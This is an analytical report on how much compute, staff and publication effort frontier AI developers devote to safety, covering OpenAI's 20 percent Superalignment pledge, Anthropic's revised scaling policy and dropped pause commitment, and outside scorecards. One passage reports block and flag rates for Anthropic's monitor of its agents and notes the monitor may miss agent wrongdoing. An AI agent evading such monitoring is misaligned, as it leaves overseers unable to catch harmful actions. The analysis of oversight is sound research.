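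The objection is reasonable, because a search of public profiles works best for a separate safety department and worst for a company that spreads its safety researchers among product teams. But the undercount would have to be very large to change the overall result. If Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the true number would be 746, or just under 7 percent of 11,000. If it missed two-thirds, the number would be 1,119, or about 10 percent.

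The total of 11,000 employees is a separate problem, because it presumably includes salespeople, lawyers and accountants. If only half of the employees do technical work, 373 people would be almost 7 percent of the technical staff. The companies could clear up most of this uncertainty themselves. Anthropic sorted a week of compute into safety and capability work, and it could sort a week of its researchers' time the same way.

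### Whether chips or people were scarcer

A low share of compute doesn't necessarily mean that a company neglects safety. Anthropic said that safety research may need less compute than training frontier models, according to Infobae, and that some of it depends more on human expertise, according to Business Today. Both points are plausible. For instance, the safety project that Anthropic handed to nine AI agents used only about $18,000 of compute, so the cost of chips is hardly an obstacle to research of that kind. A study that had to train several versions of a large model from scratch would be much harder to do with a small share of compute.

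The published shares describe what safety teams used, which can differ greatly from what they needed. For example, two companies might each use 3 of their 50 units of research compute for safety. In the first, the safety team asked for 3 units, got them, and is now looking for more researchers. In the second, the team asked for 10 units and has researchers waiting for chips. Both companies would report 6 percent, but more compute would help only the second. A record of which requests managers refused or delayed, and for how long, would distinguish the two cases, but no frontier developer is known to publish one.

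For now, a company could employ many safety researchers who use few chips, and its compute share would understate its total safety effort. The staff count can't correct for this, because it covers four companies in March, while the compute figure covers one company in July. Neither figure includes unfilled posts. If AI agents take over more safety research, compute will replace some of the human labour and the compute share will become a better guide to total effort.

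### Counting publications

Publications are the easiest evidence to collect but the least informative about resources. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a Google language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety publications changed over time.

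The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic. Finke called the fall the biggest surprise in the data, given Anthropic's reputation for caution. Finke also suggested that Anthropic might be doing as much safety research as before while the staff who build products such as Claude Code, its programming assistant, publish more. In a later version of the post, Finke added that the margins of error overlapped or nearly did, so the data hardly support a ranking of the three companies.

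Readers of that version found more serious problems. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the count had missed. This would make Anthropic's share too low, and if a growing part of its safety posts appears only on that blog, the count could also show a decline that never happened. Finke accepted the correction and said the analysis would probably need a second version.

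Another reader noted that Google DeepMind does much more scientific research unrelated to its main language models than the other two companies do. It can publish this work freely, so safety papers make up a smaller share of its publications. The same reader argued that the method couldn't answer the question, because developers rarely publish research that improves their frontier models. Finke had assumed that at least the successful results would appear after a delay of six months or so, but the reader replied that they mostly don't.

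The last objection is the most serious, because a company that withholds its capability research will seem more devoted to safety than it is. Suppose a company completes 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects in a year, then publishes 8 of each. Half of its publications are about safety, although only a tenth of its projects were. Withholding safety results could have the opposite effect. Finke mentioned hearing from safety researchers at Google DeepMind that they had more trouble than others getting resources or permission to publish, but this account is second-hand, and the number of researchers is not stated.

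Finke's own main reservation was that the method gives every publication the same weight, so a blog post that took one person a week counts as much as a paper that took ten people a year. Even a complete list of publications would therefore be a poor measure of money, staff or compute unless someone estimated the effort behind each item.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear not to have published what share of their compute, money or staff goes to safety. Outsiders have only the Glass.ai total, which includes Google DeepMind and xAI, and Finke's count of Google DeepMind's papers. Neither count includes Meta.

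OpenAI has disclosed partial figures on the resources it gives to safety work, but apparently no current total for the company. It has given figures for the overhead of its monitoring and for a shift of 5–10 percent of its compute toward safety. The 1–2 percent that its former team for controlling highly capable AI reportedly received covered only that team.

Outside researchers can estimate a company's total compute more easily than the share that goes to safety. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes estimates of the compute that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI use for research, training and inference (running finished models). Those estimates could serve as the total when calculating the safety share. The companies would have to disclose the amount that goes to safety, because a chip running a safety experiment looks much like any other chip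 from outside. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer's job is training or inference, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder.

### Spending and results

None of these measurements shows whether the safety work was good. An experiment that repeats a known result can use as many chips as one that uncovers a dangerous flaw, and spending 6 percent on the right problems could reduce risk more than spending 12 percent on the wrong ones. Gan's model depends on an assumed rate at which safety compute produces useful knowledge, and the published shares don't provide that rate.

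Headcounts have the same weakness. Mint's columnist complains that a single person was the main author of Anthropic's "Constitution", the 84-page document that sets out how Claude should behave, and takes this as a sign that the company invests too little in safety. It could equally show that one well-placed person can influence every conversation Claude has, in which case adding ten more authors might not have improved the document much.

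Counts of what safety systems block and flag come a little closer to measuring results. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions its agents made in August, which works out to over 21,000. The system that reviews the agents' work afterwards flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for another automated check, and about 50 of the most serious cases a week went to human reviewers. The low rate of blocking could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed much of what they did wrong. To show which, Anthropic would have to plant harmful actions among the ordinary ones and publish how many the monitor caught.

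## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its computing power

OpenAI made its compute pledge in the post announcing its Superalignment team, which it formed to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, gave mid-2027 as the target in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

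The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human expert, then run it at large scale on the harder problem. It first needed a way to train models on tasks that people struggle to judge. It would then search the resulting model for bad behaviour, and test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods caught them. Such a plan would probably need most of its compute late. Leike told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in 2023 that none of the existing techniques was really ready to run at scale.

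### The wording of July 2023

The pledge appears twice in OpenAI's announcement, in different words. The opening paragraph introduces the new team and says OpenAI is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, OpenAI dedicates the same 20 percent "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and adds that it expects many teams to contribute. Someone who read only the opening would reasonably conclude that the new team would get the compute, but the later wording allows it to go to any team working on the problem.

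Within weeks of the pledge, Leike told Wiblin that the compute was "allocated to solve the problem, not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his team might develop a method, and another team might then use much of the compute to scale it up. This is good evidence of what OpenAI meant, because Leike had no obvious reason to play down his own team's claim to the compute.

He also explained that "secured" meant all the compute OpenAI could use at the time, plus everything it had ordered. If the company had 100 units of compute and another 50 on order, it had pledged 30 units, not 20. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much it had ordered.

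### The refused requests

The main account of what happened inside the company is the Fortune report *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024), which is based on about six unnamed sources. According to them, OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and the Superalignment team's share never came close to 20 percent. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests.

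The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. The sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said the company had never done so and was changing the agreements.

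After resigning, Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. His post supports the general account of a compute shortage, but he did not give a percentage or say that OpenAI had broken the pledge.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when the board fired chief executive Sam Altman with Sutskever's vote, then reinstated him under pressure from the staff. They thought Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win compute for it. But another source said the shortage had existed from the start. On either account, the pledge did not determine how many chips the team got. The team had to compete for them in the ordinary budget, apparently without much success.

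The team still produced some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### Resignations and dissolution

Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. According to The Information, OpenAI said it had moved them into its broader research arm. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by calling for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn interpreted this as a preference for testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones.

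After OpenAI dissolved the team, some of the remaining staff moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left the company in April and spoke to Goldman (2024) for *Exodus at OpenAI*. He estimated that only about 16 people were left of the roughly 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most economically valuable work.

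### The pledge becomes a pledge to AI safety

In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research, and what steps it was taking. If it would not, they asked what percentage it was dedicating. Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024) published their letter.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would keep upholding the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). His letter described the pledge as at least 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and said the company had always meant it for safety work across the company. In a post on X that NDTV reproduced, Altman described the pledge as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire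 company", without limiting it to compute already secured.

The original announcement had promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, though OpenAI was right that it had not reserved all the compute for one team. Kwon and Altman now described a promise to AI safety in general. But in July 2023 OpenAI had said that the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on problems such as misuse and disinformation.

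The 2024 wording narrowed OpenAI's promise, although OpenAI presented it as a restatement. Suppose OpenAI had promised 20 units of compute and was already using 10 on preventing misuse and 2 on superintelligence alignment. It would have to add 18 units for superintelligence alignment under the 2023 wording, but only 8 for any kind of safety work under the 2024 wording, because the work on misuse would count. Bloomberg's phrase "over multiple years" also leaves out the original four-year limit.

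### What the pledge would have cost

OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, according to one of Kahn's sources. It could have meant 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year, or just 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Many outsiders took it to mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would ever use, and the senators' question is most naturally read the same way.

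To compare how much compute each reading requires, suppose OpenAI's mid-2023 capacity provides one unit of compute a year, and capacity then triples each year. The company has 1 unit in the first year, then 3, 9 and 27, or 40 units in all.

| What the 20 percent means | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of mid-2023 capacity in every year | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2% |
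| 20% of mid-2023 capacity in total, spread evenly | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 20% of all compute as it grows | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 8 | 20% |

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date", which excludes compute it acquired later. The phrase could refer to either chips or hours of computing time. If OpenAI meant chips, it pledged the use of a fifth of its 2023 chips in each of the next four years. If it meant hours, it pledged a fifth of one year's compute, spread over the four years. A fifth of all its compute, including later acquisitions, would cost 40 times as much as a fifth of one year's compute.

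The tripling is illustrative, but it is close to what OpenAI has reported. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* puts OpenAI's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that computing power grew faster, around fourfold a year, because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. With fourfold growth, the four years would add up to 85 units, and the two smaller versions of the pledge would take about 0.9 percent and 0.2 percent of that total. None of these figures covers growth up to mid-2027, when the four years end.

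As OpenAI's total compute grows, delay also reduces the share that the pledge takes up. If OpenAI supplied nothing for three years and then all 0.2 units in the fourth, the pledge would take less than 1 percent of that year's compute, compared with a fifth of the first year's. A company that has promised a fixed amount of compute without a schedule therefore has a strong financial reason to wait. The researchers would eventually get the same amount of compute, but most of it would arrive too late to shape their work before the deadline.

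### The reported 1–2 percent

The only published estimate of the team's share of computing power comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Semafor covered in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (6 April 2026). According to the newsletter Tech Brew, the investigation found that the team got only around 1–2 percent, on the oldest hardware. Tech Brew's summary omits the source of the figure and the total it is a share of.

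The team lasted a little over ten months, so the 1–2 percent figure should be compared with only the first year's share of the pledge. That share was 20 percent of mid-2023 capacity if OpenAI meant a fifth every year, or 5 percent if it meant a fifth in total, spread evenly over four years. Taken at face value, 1–2 percent is at most a tenth of the 20 percent and two-fifths of the 5 percent.

However, OpenAI's computing capacity was growing while the team existed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* dates the 0.2 gigawatts to the end of 2023 and the 0.6 to the end of 2024, so capacity in mid-2023 was probably below 0.2 gigawatts. If capacity grew steadily at a rate that tripled it each year, it averaged about 1.7 times its July 2023 level over the team's lifetime. If the team also received 1–2 percent of the compute OpenAI had at each moment, it received an average of about 1.7–3.3 percent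 of July 2023 capacity.

That is still below 5 percent, but closer to it. In the team's last weeks, when capacity would have been about 2.6 times its starting level, a 2 percent share would have just reached the 5 percent rate. Growth can't bring a 2 percent share up to 20 percent of mid-2023 capacity, because OpenAI would have needed ten times its original compute. If the pledge was for a fifth of all compute, growth makes no difference, since the amount pledged would have grown at the same pace.

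The shortfall would be larger if the pledge included chips on order, as Leike said, because OpenAI would then have promised more computing power than these calculations assume. It would also be larger if the 1–2 percent is a share of chips rather than of computing power, since old hardware would have made the team's real share smaller. But the figure leaves out any compute that other teams used for superintelligence alignment, which would count towards the pledge and reduce the shortfall.

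Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. This is fairly strong evidence that the team did not get what the opening of the announcement seemed to promise. But their account is consistent with 5 percent a year, which is also far below 20. Even the 1–2 percent would be on schedule if OpenAI had planned to supply most of the compute in the fourth year. In the example above, OpenAI would then have to provide another 14–17 percent of its mid-2023 capacity that year, which would be only about 0.5–0.6 percent of the compute it had by then.

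### Why nobody could enforce it

The pledge had three of the five features of a funded promise: a quantity, a total and a period. It did not make anyone responsible for supplying the computing power or include a way to check that it was supplied. OpenAI also did not disclose how large the total was or how much it would supply each year.

Without a schedule, the team couldn't show that OpenAI was late. If Leike asked for more chips in January 2024, for example, he couldn't cite a number that his researchers should already have had. No one was responsible for supplying the chips either, which left Leike and Sutskever in charge of the research while other executives controlled the chips. If Kahn's sources are right, McGrew could refuse the team's requests for chips without breaking any promise of his own.

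Outsiders were even less able to check the pledge. The senators could ask OpenAI whether it would keep it, and OpenAI could say yes without giving a figure. An enforceable pledge might have required the vice president of research to reserve 2,000 specified chips for superintelligence alignment from October 2023 to June 2027, and an outside auditor to report on their use every quarter. Leike could then have complained in the first week if chips were missing, and the senators could have read the auditor's reports.

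The pledge's original wording gives OpenAI a reasonable defence. The four years run until July 2027, and the company never promised all the compute to one team. It would also have been wasteful to give 25 people a fifth of the company's chips before they had methods that could use them, and Leike himself had said the methods were not ready. Spending more on the safety of current models may also have been sensible, since they already had a very large number of users.

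This defence does not explain the refused requests. A team that keeps asking for extra chips has experiments it wants to run, even if it can't yet use a fifth of the company's compute. OpenAI could have approved those requests and still saved most of the 20 percent for later. Its claim that the pledge covered the whole company would also be more convincing if OpenAI had shown how much compute the other teams used.

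OpenAI does not appear to have published any such accounting. Its statement of late 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, does not give the share of compute that goes to safety. OpenAI said it moved 5–10 percent of compute towards safety in 2026, but it did not disclose the share that safety had before, so the figure can't show how much of the pledge the company has fulfilled.

Commercial secrecy is now a weaker excuse for not accounting for the pledge. In the same statement, OpenAI said it had published its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though the numbers were competitively sensitive. To account for the pledge, OpenAI would need to publish only the amount of compute it had secured by July 2023 and the amount it has used each year since, with superintelligence alignment listed separately from other safety work. Most of those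 numbers describe hardware that is now several years old. After July 2027, OpenAI will no longer be able to say that the rest of the compute is still to come.

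## How other commitments were postponed, narrowed or withdrawn

OpenAI's compute pledge named an amount, but most safety commitments don't, so when one lapses, there is no budget figure to show why. Frontier developers have missed a promised date, published a safety report weeks after releasing the model it covered, changed a definition, withdrawn a promise and dissolved a team. A shortage of resources could explain any of these, but so could pressure from competitors, a changed view of what was useful, or work that was harder than expected.

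These companies have a great deal of money, so "lack of resources" only makes sense if it means that the people who had to carry out the promise needed staff, chips or time that the company gave to something else. A refused request, like those Fortune's sources described at OpenAI, is good evidence of this. A late document or a small team is weaker evidence, because it fits the other explanations equally well.

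### A missed date and a late report

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May, launched a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July, and published the finished framework in August. This is a clear deferral of about three months, and xAI does not appear to have given a reason for it.

A shortage of money can't have been the problem. Five people on $1 million a year each, working full time on the framework for three months, would have cost $1.25 million, a tiny sum for a company building one of the world's largest data centres. A shortage of safety staff is a more plausible explanation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, though that judgement came about a year later and xAI hadn't answered the institute's questions.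 Even if xAI also lacked such a team in 2025, it could have afforded to hire one, so the lack of staff would reflect the company's priorities.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model in April. Google had promised in the White House commitments to publish a report with each significant release. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* notes that the report came weeks late and gave few details. Google said that the March version was "experimental" and that a report would follow when the model became generally available.

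That explanation depends on what counts as a release. Someone who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in March faced the same risks whatever Google called the version. If a company can postpone a report by labelling a public model experimental, the promise to publish no longer has a fixed date. Google also said it had already tested the model. If so, only the written report was late. Competition is a more likely cause of the delay than budget, since a rival could release its next model any week and a report attracts few customers, though Google has not confirmed this.

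Safety testing also needs time, which competition may reduce more directly than any other resource. Obsolete cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. A team with plenty of chips and staff can still have too little time to investigate a worrying result.

### Anthropic's definition of ASL-4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. In September 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete, the promise covered the capabilities that would call for ASL-4 and "warning sign evaluations", which are tests of whether a model was getting close to those capabilities.

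In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. By then its policy described the ASL-4 capabilities in general terms but did not include the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic's main list of policy versions omitted the removal of the promise to define the tests, though a marked-up PDF linked from the same page showed it.

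Anthropic has two reasonable defences. It had replaced the promise seven months before it released Opus 4, and it had not decided that the model needed ASL-3, only that it couldn't rule this out. But the company's later account supports its critics on the substance. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and higher levels "largely undefined" in the hope of filling them in later. The original promise had set a deadline for defining them. Anthropic narrowed that promise by keeping general thresholds and dropping the tests.

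Anthropic says it changed its mind about how to test its models. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Since October 2024, Anthropic has instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model is far enough from a dangerous threshold. Designing tests in advance was also hard because nobody had much experience of testing for capabilities that no model yet had. This work mostly takes experts' time, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic's experts asked for more time and didn't get it.

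Another change in the same revision did involve resources. Anthropic had promised to repeat its full set of tests after every three months of improvements to an already trained model, and it lengthened the interval to six months. It explained that the shorter schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations. This small case is unusually clear because the company itself attributed a weaker commitment to the demands on its staff. Hiring more evaluators might have solved the problem without changing the schedule, although new staff take time to train and frequent tests may not have been the best use of them.

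### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

The most important withdrawal so far took effect on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of the same policy. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that general commitment.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the decision in an interview with TIME. Futurism quotes him as saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues at greater length in the policy that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, so if it stopped and others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says it would also lose its ability to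 do safety research on advanced models and to influence the rest of the industry, which could leave the world less safe than if it had carried on.

The weakest point in the argument is its timing. Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and it says in the new policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". No competitor had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. Any other developer could use Kaplan's reasoning, and if they all did, none of them would pause alone. Still, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. If they are right, Anthropic was always unlikely to keep a promise to pause alone once keeping it meant falling behind.

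But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the change was mainly about fixing design flaws and that the poor prospects for regulation were not new. He had helped develop the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025, and began pushing for the change a month later. His account is unusually frank, but he was defending his own work and his employer's decision.

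According to Karnofsky, people understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its most capable future models from theft by state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by putting so much effort into security that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's announcement cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that the highest level of security it considered was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

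He also thought the promise had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down. Staff therefore felt what he called an enormous amount of pressure to conclude that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, or that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But promises that take effect at a threshold generally have this weakness, because the more the required action would hurt the company, the more reason it has to conclude that the threshold hasn't been reached.

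A company may also go a long time without being able to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic said its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. A large laboratory trial with human participants had not settled whether the risk was high. Karnofsky expected that pausing on such uncertain evidence would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

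#### What remained of the promise

Anthropic's old promise to pause was never absolute, because it depended on what competitors did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund (2026) of the research institute GovAI point out that the 2023 version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky nevertheless accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firm commitment.

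Before Version 3.0, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if its competitors did not match them. It now starts with more modest safeguards and promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It would then delay until it could match them.

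Both situations require evidence about other companies that Anthropic may never have. If Anthropic leads by six months but suspects that a rival has an unreleased model of similar strength, it doesn't have clear evidence of a lead, so the promise to delay doesn't apply. Karnofsky himself expected these commitments to have fairly small benefits and drawbacks.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the new version but became more positive on closer study. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep a promise it wouldn't follow, and they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. They worried more that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without copying the new risk reports, in which Anthropic must explain why it went ahead. Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, most recently on 8 July 2026. The Future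 of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June, was still urging the company to restore the pause.

#### Whether money could have saved it

There is good evidence here that competition and technical difficulty played a part, but not that Anthropic simply lacked money. If Karnofsky is right, a larger security budget could not have bought protection against the strongest attackers in two years. Anthropic would instead have had to delay models, which it decided was too great a sacrifice. This differs from the case of a safety team that asks for 500 chips and gets 100.

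Preparations for ASL-4 suffered from a lack of commitment inside the company. Karnofsky describes the goals as "daunting and abstract", without the urgency that staff had felt about ASL-3. The choice seemed to be between long-shot projects that would probably waste resources and gradual security improvements, made in the hope that the stricter requirements wouldn't apply soon. Staff had little reason to ask for a large budget for work they didn't expect to succeed. Doubts about the promise came before the lack of budget, which an outsider who saw only the spending might mistake for the reason the promise failed.

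Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause partly with a published list of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. Williams and Freund suggested that the company could have promised minimum staffing or investment for those goals, which they thought would cost relatively little, but Anthropic didn't do so in version 3.0. The new goals may be more achievable than the old ones, but outsiders still can't tell how many people or chips the company has set aside for them.

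### OpenAI's Mission Alignment team

OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026. The team was mainly meant to help employees and the public understand the company's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, rather than to do technical research on controlling models, as its name might suggest. OpenAI moved its six or seven members to other parts of the company, gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist, and described the change as routine reorganisation.

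OpenAI probably did not close the team to save money, because it kept the staff and a team of that size would have been a negligible part of its costs. The little that is public best fits a change of judgement about how to organise the work. It is also hard to say which commitment lapsed. OpenAI does not appear to have promised to keep the team at a certain size or for a certain time, so it could close the team without breaking any specific promise.

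The case shows that a team's existence guarantees little. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024, outsiders could compare what had happened with the company's pledge of 20 percent of some of its compute. They have no such measure for the Mission Alignment team, so they cannot tell whether its former members now spend all their time on the same work or none of it.

### Two scorecards

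Individual cases can mislead because failures attract more attention than promises that companies keep. Two assessments each cover many commitments, but neither measures budgets.

For the White House study, Wang and colleagues had two researchers separately score each of the 16 companies on the 30 indicators. The two agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 decisions, and the whole group settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, which leaves a company a lot of room to argue that it has kept its promises.

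Anthropic (24 of 30 points), Google (23) and Microsoft (22) came just behind OpenAI. Apple, in last place, had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Some members are among the richest companies in the sample, so their scores may partly reflect the money and staff they have for writing public documents. But Nvidia, also very rich, scored only 50 percent, and the members' business models also fit the commitments better.

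One indicator partly concerns resources. The companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which deal with harmful uses of their products. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did. Both apparently qualified on authority, since their teams took part in checks before a launch and could use a full range of tools against malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, which scored highest overall, may still have supported their teams well, but the study didn't find enough public evidence that they did.

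Some high scores overstate what the companies did. The companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them earned the points automatically because they didn't make such models. The 17 percent average for protecting model weights appears elsewhere in the paper as 22.9 percent. The lower figure must be right, because only five companies scored above zero and none earned more than two of the three points, which caps the average at about 21 percent.

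The study can't show whether companies postponed anything, because most of the White House commitments had no deadlines. A company that started the work late would get the same score as one that started immediately.

The Future of Life Institute tracks companies over time in its index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and no company got more than a C+.

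| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Competition seems a better explanation than a shortage of funds, since the four companies have very different budgets.

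Anthropic's overall grade did not fall after it dropped its commitment to pause, and its safety framework still had the best grade. The reviewers may have given it credit for the new risk reports or graded it against companies with worse frameworks. The overall grades alone did not show the most important withdrawal of the year.

The institute has a long-standing stake in whether companies keep promises to pause, because it organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also points out that several panel members share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. Anyone can check the finding about weakened pledges against the companies' own policies, as Anthropic's case shows, so this lack of neutrality matters more for the letter grades. The reviewers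 decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

The grades also depend on what companies disclose. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three companies that failed, didn't answer the institute's survey, and neither did Alibaba. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights, because customers can add their own safety controls to those models. That could explain part of a low score, but not why Mistral lacks the full safety framework it agreed in Seoul to publish.

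### Why postponement looks cheap

OpenAI pledged a fixed amount of compute, so as its total compute grew, keeping the pledge later would take a smaller share of it. A promise that grows with the company has a similar weakness. Suppose a company promises 20 percent of its compute to safety each year but supplies only 5 percent. Its capacity triples every year, from 1 unit to 3, 9 and 27. Over those four years it owes 8 units and supplies 2. In the fifth year its capacity is 81 units, and the 6-unit shortfall is only 7.4 percent of that.

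| Year | Capacity | Owed (20%) | Supplied (5%) | Total shortfall so far | Shortfall as a share of next year's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 7.2% |
| 4 | 27 | 5.4 | 1.35 | 6.00 | 7.4% |

The same behaviour would look much worse if capacity stayed at 1 unit a year, because the company would be 0.6 units behind after four years, or 60 percent of its fifth-year capacity. When capacity triples, an existing shortfall shrinks to a third of its former share of capacity every year, so a manager can always say that catching up will be easier next year.

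The manager can make the same argument a year later. If the company again supplies only 5 percent in the fifth year, its shortfall grows to just over 18 units, which is still only 7.5 percent of the sixth year's capacity of 243. However long the company waits, the shortfall never exceeds about 7.5 percent of the following year's capacity, so it never becomes alarming enough to force a decision.

To catch up in the fifth year, the company would have to give safety that year's 20 percent of capacity on top of the 7.4 percent, raising safety's share from 5 percent to more than 27 percent. Managers of other research would have to give up almost a quarter of the company's chips in a single year, and the safety team would need enough people to use them.

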